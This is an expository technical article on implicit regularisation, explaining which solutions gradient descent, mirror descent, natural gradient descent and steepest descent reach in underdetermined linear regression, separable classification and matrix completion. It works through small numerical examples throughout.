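# Implicit Regularisation by Optimisers in Linear Models and Matrix Factorisation

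## Many solutions fit the same data

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when nothing in the objective favours them. It matters when a model has more parameters than its training data can determine. Infinitely many parameter settings then usually fit the data exactly, with zero training loss, but give different predictions on new inputs. Which one training reaches depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss. In explicit regularisation, the user instead adds a term to the objective, often a penalty on large parameters, and the optimiser minimises the sum.

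Linear models and matrix factorisations are simple enough that one can often work out exactly which solution the optimiser reaches. They are also closer to deep learning than they look, since a product of two matrices is a two-layer neural network without the nonlinearity.

### Regression with too few examples

Suppose there are N training examples, each with an input vector xₙ of d numbers and a target yₙ. A linear model with parameters w predicts the inner product ⟨w, xₙ⟩, and training lowers the total loss L(w) = Σₙ ℓ(⟨w, xₙ⟩, yₙ), where ℓ is, say, half the squared error. If N is smaller than d, and some w fits every example, the set of global minima is

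G = {w : ⟨w, xₙ⟩ = yₙ for every n}.

The problem is underdetermined, meaning it has fewer constraints than unknowns, so G is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, with at least d − N dimensions. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that G is the same for any loss that vanishes only at the right prediction, so replacing the squared error with another such loss does not narrow the choice.

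In linear models, the shape of the loss surface does not favour any solution in G, because no minimum is flatter than another. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) note in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the matrix of second derivatives is identical at every point of G. For half the squared error, this matrix is XᵀX everywhere, where X is the matrix with the inputs as its rows. Any preference for one solution over another therefore has to come from the path that training takes.

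### Where gradient descent stops

Gradient descent repeats the update wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ∇L(wₜ), with step size ηₜ. By the chain rule,

∇L(w) = Σₙ ℓ′(⟨w, xₙ⟩, yₙ) xₙ,

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Each ℓ′ is just a number, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, at every w. It always lies in their span, the set of all such weighted sums. However many steps gradient descent takes, the total displacement wₜ − w₀ lies in that span too.

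That is nearly the whole proof. Suppose the iterates converge to a point w∞ in G, and let w be any other point of G. Both give the same predictions on the training inputs, so ⟨w − w∞, xₙ⟩ = 0 for every n. The difference w − w∞ is therefore perpendicular to the span, and so to w∞ − w₀, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w − w₀‖² = ‖w − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w₀‖².

Gradient descent converges to the global minimum nearest its starting point in Euclidean distance. If it starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y when the inputs are linearly independent.

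The argument identifies the point that gradient descent converges to, assuming that it converges. Convergence is easy to check for the squared loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) does so for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which w follows dw/dt = −∇L(w). The errors r = Xw − y then obey dr/dt = −XXᵀr and decay exponentially. Zhao also compares the result with ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty λ‖w‖²/2 to the objective. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution tends to the same minimum-norm point that gradient descent finds without a penalty.

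A second version of the proof generalises better. In *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) observe that gradient descent from zero ends at a point that satisfies both w = Xᵀν for some vector ν (the span condition) and Xw = y (the fit). These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions for minimising ½‖w‖² subject to Xw = y. To extend the argument to another method, one finds a set that the method's path cannot leave, then looks for a constrained problem whose KKT conditions describe that set. This works for some methods with a non-Euclidean geometry.

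When gradient descent starts from zero, changing the step size, using mini-batches or adding momentum does not take the iterates out of the span of the inputs. The step size affects only how fast the iterates move and whether they converge. A mini-batch gradient, computed from a random subset of the examples, is a weighted sum of the inputs in that subset, so it lies in the span of all the inputs. Momentum adds to each step a multiple of the previous one, so every step stays in the span if the first one does. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) states more generally that any method stays in the span if it starts there and forms only linear combinations of gradients, stochastic gradients and earlier iterates. The method must start in the span because any component of the starting point outside it can carry over to later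 iterates, and may be rescaled if the method rescales earlier iterates.

### One equation, three answers

The smallest interesting case has one example and two parameters, such as x = [1, 2] and y = 1. The solutions form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)·(1, 2), so at every point off the line, the partial derivative with respect to w₂ is twice the one with respect to w₁. We can compare three methods that start at zero.

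Gradient descent moves along (1, 2) to the point s·(1, 2) with 5s = 1, which is (0.2, 0.4). With a step size of 0.2, it gets there in one step.

Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the largest partial derivative. Here that is always w₂, so w₁ stays at zero, and the method stops at (0, 0.5).

Sign descent uses only the sign of each partial derivative and moves every parameter by the same amount. It follows the direction (1, 1) and converges to (1/3, 1/3) if its steps shrink with the error.

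| Method | End point | Sum of absolute values (ℓ₁) | Euclidean norm (ℓ₂) | Largest absolute value (ℓ∞) | Prediction for [1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.60 | **0.447** | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0.5) | **0.50** | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.471 | **0.33** | 0.33 |

All three models fit the example exactly. They agree on inputs proportional to [1, 2] and differ on all others. For the input [1, 0], one predicts 0 and another predicts 1/3. Each end point also minimises one of the norms over the whole line of solutions, as marked in bold. Gerbelot and colleagues describe coordinate and sign descent as gradient descent with step length measured in the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms respectively, which accounts for the match in this example. In larger problems, however, a method can fail to minimise the norm used to measure its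 steps.

Three popular optimisers, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, reach the same solution as sign descent here. They are adaptive methods, which divide each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. Wilson and colleagues proved that if X·sign(Xᵀy) = c·y for some c, then all three, started at zero, converge to a multiple of sign(Xᵀy). In the example, Xᵀy = (1, 2), so sign(Xᵀy) = (1, 1). The condition holds with c = 3, and the limit is again (1/3, 1/3). The proof leaves out a small constant ε that these methods add to the denominator, an omission that later became important.

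The solution gradient descent reaches also depends on where it starts. At (1, 1) the prediction is 2 above the target, so gradient descent moves in the direction (−1, −2) and ends at (0.6, 0.2). This is the solution nearest to (1, 1), and its norm is well above the minimum.

### Losses with no finite minimum

So far the best prediction has been y itself, and we could ask which weights the optimiser converges to. In classification, the label y is usually +1 or −1, the model predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, and the usual losses, such as the exponential loss exp(−y⟨w, x⟩) and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), keep falling as y⟨w, x⟩ grows. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly, then scaling up that w always lowers the loss. No finite w attains the infimum of zero, so the weights grow without bound as the optimiser drives the loss towards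 zero, and they have no limit point.

Only the direction of w affects the predicted labels, so the useful limit is that of w/‖w‖. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) found this limit for gradient descent in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The weights behave like ŵ·log t plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score yₙ⟨ŵ, xₙ⟩ of at least 1. The direction of ŵ has the largest margin, meaning that ŵ scaled to unit norm makes the smallest score on the training set as large as possible. ŵ is also the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method that maximises the margin explicitly.

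The exponential loss scales each example in the gradient by exp(−score). As the model's weights grow, the examples with the smallest scores come to dominate the sum, and the accumulated gradient becomes a non-negative combination of those examples alone. This is the KKT condition of the maximum-margin problem.

For the single example x = [1, 2], y = 1, gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero gives the weights w(t) = (0.2, 0.4)·log(1 + 5t). They pass through the least-squares solution and keep growing along the same ray. Starting at (1, 1) instead adds a fixed offset, which becomes negligible as the weights grow without bound. The limit direction of gradient descent therefore doesn't depend on the start, whereas the limit point under squared loss did. Gunasekar and colleagues found that this difference often extends to other optimisers.

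The weights approach their limit direction very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost every dataset the distance between the current direction and the limit direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving that distance means going from t steps to roughly t². Soudry and colleagues give this slow convergence as a reason why further training can help even after every training example is classified correctly. It is also a reason to be cautious about applying theorems about the limit direction to runs of ordinary length.

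### Matrices and their norms

When the parameters form a matrix W, we can list its entries as one long vector, and the span argument applies unchanged. We can also measure the size of a matrix by its singular values. A matrix maps the unit circle (or sphere) to an ellipse (or ellipsoid), and its singular values are the lengths of the half-axes. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, the nuclear norm is their sum, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. These are the ℓ₂, ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms of the list of singular values.

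The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and flips vectors along (1, −1) without changing their length. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so its Frobenius norm is √10 ≈ 3.16, its nuclear norm is 4 and its spectral norm is 3.

Now suppose the bottom-right entry z is unknown, and the task is to fill it in from the other three. This is a small matrix completion problem, and every value of z fits the data.

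| Missing entry z | Singular values | Frobenius | Nuclear | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.24, 2.24 | 3.16 | 4.47 | **2.24** |
| 0 | 2.56, 1.56 | **3.00** | 4.12 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3.16 | **4.00** | 3.00 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Each norm is smallest at a different completion, and the only rank-one completion, z = 4, minimises none of them. If W must also be positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues), then z cannot be below 4, and the rank-one matrix minimises all three norms. Gradient descent on W from zero leaves z at 0, because the loss does not depend on z and so its gradient with respect to z is always zero. Gradient descent on two factors U and V, with W = UVᵀ, has the same set of global minima in W but follows a different path, often towards solutions of low nuclear norm.

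### How the question arose

Interest in implicit regularisation began with neural networks. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer and no explicit regularisation on two labelled image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as more units were added, although the textbook expectation was overfitting. Replacing stochastic gradients with a deterministic method made almost no difference, so randomness was not the explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that optimisation was biased towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm. They argued by analogy with matrix factorisation, where the nuclear norm of W equals the minimum of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), in Frobenius norms, over all factorisations of W.

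Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network still fitted the training images perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and no explicit regulariser, the same network reached 85.75% test accuracy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks were in effect a simple class of models, they should have failed to fit random labels.

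In the same work, Zhang and colleagues showed that a smaller norm does not always mean better predictions, so knowing which solution an optimiser finds is not enough to know whether it predicts well. An exact minimum-norm fit to MNIST had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

To compare optimisers, Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which one feature equals the label, two are constant, and the rest are each unique to one example. Adaptive methods give the label feature and the two constants equal weight, so the constants together outweigh the label feature and every new example is classified as positive. Gradient descent classifies new examples perfectly. On CIFAR-10, their best test error was 7.65% with stochastic gradient descent and 9.60% with the best adaptive method.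 Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reproduced this gap and then eliminated it by tuning momentum and ε, which earlier comparisons had left at default values. With a very large ε, Adam approximates gradient descent with momentum, so a thoroughly tuned Adam should never do worse. The theorem about the constructed problem still holds for ε = 0, but the image results mostly reflect how people tuned Adam in 2017.

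Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, as they already do with architectures, rather than judge them only on how fast they converge.

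## Mirror descent and natural gradient descent on regression problems

Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm because each of its steps is a weighted sum of the inputs. Mirror descent takes the same kind of steps in transformed coordinates. The transformation determines which quantity the limit point minimises, so mirror descent is perhaps the simplest optimiser that one can design to reach a particular kind of solution. Natural gradient descent follows the same path as mirror descent when the steps are infinitesimal, but with finite steps it usually ends at a different point.

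### The mirror descent update

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin introduced mirror descent in 1983 for optimisation in non-Euclidean geometries. The method needs a potential ψ, a strictly convex and differentiable function of the parameters. The potential defines a measure of distance, the Bregman divergence:

D(w, v) = ψ(w) − ψ(v) − ⟨∇ψ(v), w − v⟩.

The Bregman divergence D(w, v) is the gap, at the point w, between ψ and its tangent plane at v. Because ψ is strictly convex, the gap is positive unless w = v. D(w, v) generally differs from D(v, w), so D is not a metric. For ψ(w) = ½‖w‖², D(w, v) is half the squared Euclidean distance between w and v.

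Each step of mirror descent trades a lower linearised loss against staying close to the current point:

wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises ηₜ⟨∇L(wₜ), w⟩ + D(w, wₜ).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives an equivalent form,

∇ψ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(wₜ) − ηₜ∇L(wₜ).

The link function ∇ψ is an invertible map from the parameters w to dual variables ∇ψ(w). A step of mirror descent converts w to dual variables, subtracts a multiple of the ordinary gradient of the loss at w, and converts the result back. When ψ(w) = ½‖w‖², the link function is the identity and mirror descent is gradient descent.

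The standard non-Euclidean example is the entropy potential ψ(w) = Σᵢ (wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ), for positive parameters. Its link function takes the logarithm of each parameter, so the update multiplies each wᵢ by exp(−η·∂L/∂wᵢ). Parameters stay positive, and small ones move slowly.

### Which solution mirror descent reaches

Theorem 1 of Gunasekar and colleagues covers any strongly convex potential and any loss that vanishes only at the right prediction. If mirror descent on a linear model converges to a point w∞ with zero loss, then w∞ is the solution closest to the start in Bregman divergence:

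w∞ = the w in G that minimises D(w, w₀).

If the start w₀ is the minimum of ψ, then ∇ψ(w₀) = 0 and w∞ is simply the solution with the smallest potential.

The proof repeats the span argument in the dual variables. Adding up the updates gives

∇ψ(wₜ) − ∇ψ(w₀) = −Σₛ ηₛ∇L(wₛ), with s running from 0 to t − 1.

Every gradient on the right is in the span of the inputs, so the dual displacement and its limit are too. Now consider the problem of minimising D(w, w₀) subject to ⟨w, xₙ⟩ = yₙ for every n. Its KKT conditions are

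∇ψ(w) − ∇ψ(w₀) = Σₙ νₙxₙ for some numbers νₙ, and ⟨w, xₙ⟩ = yₙ for every n.

The limit point satisfies the first condition because of the path the iterates took and the second because it fits the data. The problem is convex with linear constraints, so any point that satisfies both conditions is a minimiser, and strict convexity makes that minimiser unique.

Pythagoras' theorem has a counterpart here too. For any three points,

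D(w, w₀) = D(w, w∞) + D(w∞, w₀) + ⟨∇ψ(w∞) − ∇ψ(w₀), w − w∞⟩.

When w is another solution, w − w∞ is perpendicular to every input, so the last term vanishes. This leaves the Euclidean identity with divergences in place of squared distances.

As with gradient descent, the solution does not depend on the step sizes or the choice of mini-batches. However, mirror descent stays within a set that is flat in the dual variables but usually curved in w, whereas gradient descent stays within a set that is flat in w.

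### The entropy potential on the small example

With x = [1, 2] and y = 1 again, mirror descent with the entropy potential starts at (1, 1), which minimises the potential because log 1 = 0. The dual variables must remain a multiple of (1, 2), so log w = s·(1, 2) for some number s. Then w = (eˢ, e²ˢ), which lies on the parabola w₂ = w₁². Substituting this into w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives 2w₁² + w₁ − 1 = 0, whose positive root is w₁ = 0.5.

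Mirror descent therefore ends at (0.5, 0.25), whereas gradient descent from the same start ends at (0.6, 0.2). The mirror descent solution is the closest to (1, 1) in entropy divergence, at 0.557 compared with 0.572 for the gradient descent solution. The gradient descent solution is the closest in Euclidean distance, at 0.894 compared with 0.901. These margins are small, but for the input [1, 0] the mirror descent model predicts 0.5 and the gradient descent model predicts 0.6.

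The difference grows if training starts near zero. From (0.01, 0.01), gradient descent ends at about (0.204, 0.398), close to its minimum-norm solution. Mirror descent with the entropy potential ends at about (0.068, 0.466), much closer to (0, 0.5), the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. Malitsky and Posch (2025), in *Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems*, trace this preference for sparse solutions to the divergence itself. From a start with every parameter equal to a small ε, the divergence contains the term log(1/ε)·Σᵢwᵢ, which outweighs the rest as ε shrinks. (Gradient descent on squared parameters, w = u², approximates the same update when its steps are small.)

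### Picking a potential for its regulariser

Theorem 1 can also guide the choice of potential. Given a convex regulariser, one can use it as the potential, or approximate it with a smooth, strictly convex function. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (Azizan and Hassibi, 2018) tests this on sparse recovery, with 50 equations, 100 unknowns and a true solution with 10 non-zero entries. The ℓ₁ norm is the usual regulariser for this problem, but it is neither differentiable nor strictly convex, so the experiment used the ℓ₁.₁ norm. Mirror descent recovered the true solution after about 10,000 steps, with no penalty in the objective.

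Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Convergence of Matrix Stochastic Mirror Descent*, did the same for matrices. Their potential is the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, and p = 1.05 makes it close to the nuclear norm. They tested it on matrix completion, with 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and between 10% and 90% of the entries known. Mirror descent had a lower error than two standard algorithms for low-rank completion at every sampling rate, most clearly when few entries were known. However, all three methods ran for only 200 iterations, and the two competitors used a single fixed setting each. The experiment shows that the potential steers training towards low-rank matrices, as the theorem predicts, but is weaker evidence that mirror descent is the better algorithm.

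### Equality constraints and maximum entropy

The parameters may also have to satisfy linear equations Aw = h, such as summing to one. Constrained mirror descent minimises the same objective at each step, but only over points that satisfy these equations. In the dual variables, this adds a weighted sum of the rows of A to the usual update. The dual displacement therefore stays in the span of the inputs and the rows of A, so a limit that fits the data satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising the divergence from the start under both sets of constraints. Gunasekar and colleagues show in Theorem 1a that if some point fits the data and satisfies Aw = h, and if the loss goes to zero, the method converges to whichever of these points has the smallest divergence from the start.

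With the entropy potential, the constraint Σᵢwᵢ = 1 and a uniform start, mirror descent converges to the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. For example, suppose three outcomes have values 1, 2 and 3, and the only data point is that their mean under the distribution is 2.5. This is a regression problem with x = [1, 2, 3] and y = 2.5. By the KKT conditions, the probabilities are in the proportions 1 : a : a², and setting the mean to 2.5 gives a² − a − 3 = 0. Mirror descent therefore converges to about (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). Gradient descent under the same constraint converges to about (0.083, 0.333, 0.583), which also has mean 2.5 but a slightly lower entropy, 0.888 against 0.901.

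The theorem covers equality constraints only. The entropy potential keeps the parameters positive without any inequality constraint, because its updates are multiplicative.

### Two kinds of momentum

In mirror descent one can add momentum in two places. Dual momentum adds a multiple of the previous change in the dual variables:

∇ψ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(wₜ) + βₜ(∇ψ(wₜ) − ∇ψ(wₜ₋₁)) − ηₜ∇L(·).

Primal momentum extrapolates the parameters first and applies the link function afterwards:

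∇ψ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(wₜ + βₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)) − ηₜ∇L(·).

In both cases the optimiser may compute the gradient at wₜ or at a point extrapolated from it. That choice does not matter here, since the gradient is in the span of the inputs at both points.

The result still holds with dual momentum, because each dual change is a multiple of the last change plus a gradient, and so lies in the span of the inputs if all earlier changes do. Gunasekar and colleagues prove this as Theorem 1b for runs that start at the minimum of ψ. For the squared loss, we can also see this by writing ∇ψ(wₜ) = Xᵀνₜ for such a run, where νₜ has one entry per training example. With half the squared error and no momentum, the update reduces to νₜ₊₁ = νₜ − ηₜ(Xwₜ − y). This is plain gradient descent on the dual of the problem of minimising ψ over G, and dual momentum is ordinary momentum on ν. *Iterative regularization for low complexity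 regularizers* (2022) notes that imaging researchers had long used the method under the name "linearized Bregman iterations". For noisy data, *Don't relax* (2017) gives early-stopping rules for both plain and accelerated gradient descent on the dual.

Primal momentum breaks the result because the link function is generally nonlinear. In the small example, mirror descent stays on the parabola w₂ = w₁². Extrapolating along the straight line through two points of the parabola gives a point below it, and applying the logarithm then gives dual variables outside the span of the inputs. If the first step reaches (p, p²) and the momentum coefficient is β, the extrapolated point has

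w₁² − w₂ = β(1 + β)(p − 1)²,

which is positive for every β > 0 unless the first step was zero. Once the iterate is off the parabola, mirror descent without momentum does not bring it back, because its steps preserve the ratio w₂/w₁². A single use of primal momentum is therefore enough to change the end point, and this is Proposition 2a of Gunasekar and colleagues. (Their printed proof omits the contribution of w₀ to the momentum term, but the conclusion holds with the term restored.)

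For example, with the loss (u − y)², where u is the prediction, a first mirror descent step of size 0.05 moves from (1, 1) to about (0.819, 0.670). If the second step uses momentum with β = 0.5 and later steps use none, mirror descent ends near (0.508, 0.246). In their experiments, Gunasekar and colleagues used momentum at every step and found that the limit point changed with the momentum parameters. For quadratic potentials the link function is linear, so the two kinds of momentum coincide.

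### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, also works in a non-Euclidean geometry but needs no dual variables. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a positive definite matrix H(w), the metric, which defines lengths near the point w:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜH(wₜ)⁻¹∇L(wₜ).

If the metric is the matrix of second derivatives of a potential, H(w) = ∇²ψ(w), the method approximates mirror descent. Gerbelot and colleagues derive it by replacing the Bregman divergence in the mirror descent step with its second-order expansion around wₜ. As the steps shrink to zero the two methods become the same flow. By the chain rule, d∇ψ(w)/dt = ∇²ψ(w)·dw/dt, so the equations

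dw/dt = −∇²ψ(w)⁻¹∇L(w) and d∇ψ(w)/dt = −∇L(w)

describe the same path, and Theorem 1 applies to both.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro showed in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) that, with finite steps, natural gradient descent holds both the gradient and the metric fixed during each step, while mirror descent holds only the gradient fixed and lets the metric change. Within each step, natural gradient descent therefore moves in a straight line in w, and mirror descent in a straight line in ∇ψ(w). For a quadratic potential ψ(w) = ½wᵀDw, the metric is the constant matrix D, so for every step size both methods are gradient descent with the gradient multiplied by D⁻¹.

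In the small example, the metric of the entropy potential is diagonal with entries 1/wᵢ, so it is the identity at (1, 1). With the loss (u − y)², the prediction at this point is 3, the error is 2, and the gradient is (4, 8). A natural gradient step of size 0.05 moves the weights to (0.8, 0.6). This point is on the tangent to the parabola at (1, 1) and below the parabola, which passes through (0.8, 0.64). If training continues from there by the flow, the ratio w₂/w₁² stays at 0.6/0.64 = 0.9375. Solving w₁ + 2·0.9375·w₁² = 1 gives an end point near (0.511, 0.245).

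| Method, starting at (1, 1) | End point | w₂/w₁² |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, with or without dual momentum | (0.5, 0.25) | 1 |
| Mirror descent, primal momentum 0.5 in one step | (0.508, 0.246) | 0.954 |
| Natural gradient: one step of 0.05, then the flow | (0.511, 0.245) | 0.938 |
| Natural gradient: steps of 0.05 throughout | (0.515, 0.2425) | 0.914 |
| Natural gradient: one step of 0.1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.556 |

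The last row is the gradient descent solution. Since the metric at (1, 1) is the identity, the first natural gradient step is an ordinary gradient step, and a single step of size 0.1 reaches zero loss. Changing the step size alone can thus move the answer from the entropy solution to the Euclidean one. Gunasekar and colleagues state in Proposition 3a that, in this example, one finite step followed by the flow misses the minimum-divergence solution for almost every step size. The error in a single small step is of order η², and a run needs on the order of 1/η steps, so the total error shrinks in proportion to η.

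Some metrics have no potential. A metric H is the second derivative of some function only if ∂Hᵢⱼ/∂wₖ = ∂Hᵢₖ/∂wⱼ for all i, j and k, and even a simple metric such as H(w) = I + wwᵀ violates this condition. Natural gradient descent is still well defined for such a metric, but there is no corresponding Bregman divergence for it to minimise, and Theorem 1 does not apply even to infinitesimal steps.

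### When mirror descent converges

Theorem 1 identifies the limit of a run that reaches zero loss, but does not show that any run reaches zero loss. Azizan and Hassibi proved convergence for many potentials, with an argument that also gives a second proof of the theorem. On a linear model, one step of mirror descent changes the divergence D(w, wₜ) by the same amount for every solution w, because the change depends on w only through its predictions ⟨w, xₙ⟩, which equal yₙ for every solution. If the steps are small enough, this change is a decrease, so the iterates get closer to every solution. The total decrease cannot exceed the initial divergence, so the errors must go to zero. The solution that was closest at the start is still the closest at the end, so it is the limit.

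For a convex loss, "small enough" means that ψ − ηLₙ is convex for the loss Lₙ on each example. Akhtiamov and colleagues extended the convergence result to matrix parameters and, under stronger assumptions on the potential, showed that the expected squared distance to the limit shrinks exponentially. Their rate does not cover every potential built from powers p between 1 and 2. It fails if the region considered in the proof contains a singular matrix, which could well happen when the aim is low rank.

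The entropy potential satisfies neither condition. Its second derivatives 1/wᵢ tend to zero as the parameters grow, so it is not strongly convex over all positive parameters, and no fixed step size η keeps ψ − ηLₙ convex everywhere. The characterisation of the limit still holds, since Azizan and Hassibi's version needs only strict convexity, but the iterates may not converge. Malitsky and Posch proved that for any nonzero data matrix and any fixed step size, some targets make every solution unstable, so that iterates starting nearby move away.

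The mirror sharpness defined in *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability* (Wang and Garg, 2026) can be used to compute where this happens. It is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, relative to the curvature of the potential, and steps of size η are locally stable where it is below 2/η. In the small example with loss (u − y)², the mirror sharpness is 2(w₁ + 4w₂), which is 3 at (0.5, 0.25), so a fixed step must be below 2/3. With a larger step, mirror descent would in general fail to converge. It would not reach a flatter solution, because (0.5, 0.25) is the only solution on the parabola. If the target is y instead of 1, the sharpness is at least 2y at every solution, so a step of 0.05 is unstable for any y above 20.

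Malitsky and Posch avoid the problem by recomputing the step size at each iteration. For the loss L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖² with gradient g, they use the smaller of L(w)/Σᵢwᵢgᵢ² and 1.79/maxᵢ|gᵢ|. The first expression estimates how far to step based on the current loss, given that the minimum loss is zero. The second keeps the exponents in the multiplicative update at most 1.79, so the proof can bound the exponential by a quadratic using eᵗ ≤ 1 + t + t². The method converges to a non-negative solution whenever one exists, and the lowest loss reached in k steps falls at least as fast as 1/k.

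## Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Steepest descent measures every step in the same norm, whereas mirror descent uses a Bregman divergence, whose geometry can change from point to point. On regression problems, steepest descent ends at the solution nearest its start in the chosen norm only in special cases, such as gradient descent, which uses the Euclidean norm. On separable classification problems, it maximises the margin in the chosen norm, for any norm and any starting point.

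### The update

Each step trades a lower linearised loss against the squared length of the step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηₜΔₜ, where Δₜ is the v that minimises ⟨∇L(wₜ), v⟩ + ½‖v‖².

The best direction is the unit vector p that has the largest inner product with −∇L(wₜ), and this inner product is the dual norm of the gradient, ‖∇L(wₜ)‖\*. Moving a length s along p makes the expression equal to −s‖∇L(wₜ)‖\* + ½s², which is smallest at s = ‖∇L(wₜ)‖\*. So Δₜ = ‖∇L(wₜ)‖\* p.

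| Norm | Dual norm | Method | Step Δ for the gradient (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | Gradient descent | (1, 2) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | Coordinate descent | (0, 2) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Sign descent | (3, 3) |

In the ℓ1 norm, a step of a given length achieves the most descent by changing only the parameter whose partial derivative is largest in magnitude. In the ℓ∞ norm, once one parameter moves by some amount, the others can move by the same amount without making the step longer, so they all move. The best direction is not always unique. For example, if two partial derivatives tie for the largest, coordinate descent may change either parameter or both.

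*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies a normalised version that moves a length ηₜ along p, however small the gradient. With the ℓ∞ norm, this is the usual form of sign descent.

### When the nearest solution is the limit

S(z) denotes the steepest descent step when the negative gradient is z. Steepest descent from zero ends at the sum of its steps, Σₜ ηₜS(zₜ), where zₜ = −∇L(wₜ). By the KKT conditions, the solution with the smallest norm has the form S(Σₙ νₙxₙ), which is a single steepest descent step for some linear combination of the inputs. Mirror descent with the potential ½‖w‖² ends at a point of this form because it applies S to the sum of the scaled negative gradients. Steepest descent applies S to each negative gradient separately, so it generally ends at a different point.

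The order does not matter if S is linear, as it is for quadratic norms ‖v‖ = √(vᵀDv) with D positive definite, where S(z) = D⁻¹z. Steepest descent is then mirror descent with a quadratic potential, and it converges to the solution nearest its starting point in that norm.

The order also does not matter if there is only one training example. Every gradient is then a multiple of x, and S(cx) = c·S(x) for every number c. As long as S(x) is unique, steepest descent stays on one line and stops at the solution nearest its start in the chosen norm. If it starts from zero, that solution has norm |y|/‖x‖\*. This is why gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign descent each minimised their own norm in the case x = [1, 2], y = 1.

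### A failure with two examples

With two examples, the gradient combines the inputs in proportions that change during training. Gunasekar and colleagues show the effect of this in their Example 4, where the inputs are [1, 1, 1] and [1, 2, 0], the targets are 1 and 10, and the loss is (u − y)². They ran steepest descent from zero in the ℓ4/3 norm. The end point changed with the step size, and even for infinitesimal steps it was not the solution with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. Ties between steepest directions cannot explain this, because in this norm every non-zero gradient has a unique steepest direction.

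The dual of the ℓ4/3 norm is the ℓ4 norm, and S(z) has entries zᵢ³/‖z‖₄². At the start, the predictions fall short of the targets by 1 and 10, so z is proportional to (11, 21, 1). Cubing these entries gives (1331, 9261, 1), so the first parameter moves about a seventh as fast as the second. Later the first prediction overshoots its target, and z approaches a multiple of (−0.2, 0.8, −1.2). The cubes are then about (−0.008, 0.5, −1.7), so the first parameter barely moves and keeps almost all of its early gain.

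| | End point | ℓ4/3 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent, infinitesimal steps | (0.28, 4.86, −4.14) | 7.65 |
| Smallest ℓ4/3 norm | (0.00, 5.00, −4.00) | 7.58 |

The norms are within 1% of each other, but for the input [1, 0, 0] one model predicts 0.28 and the other almost exactly 0.

### Coordinate descent and the ℓ1 path

Statisticians had already worked out when the rule fails for coordinate descent. With infinitesimal steps, the method is the same as forward stagewise selection, which repeatedly nudges the coefficient of the feature most correlated with the current errors. The ℓ1 regularisation path, known for squared loss as the lasso path, consists of the minimisers of L(w) + λ‖w‖₁ as λ falls to zero, and it ends at a solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues credit Efron and co-workers (2004) with showing that coordinate descent follows this path if no parameter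 ever reverses direction along it. If one does, the two paths separate and coordinate descent can end at a solution with a larger ℓ1 norm.

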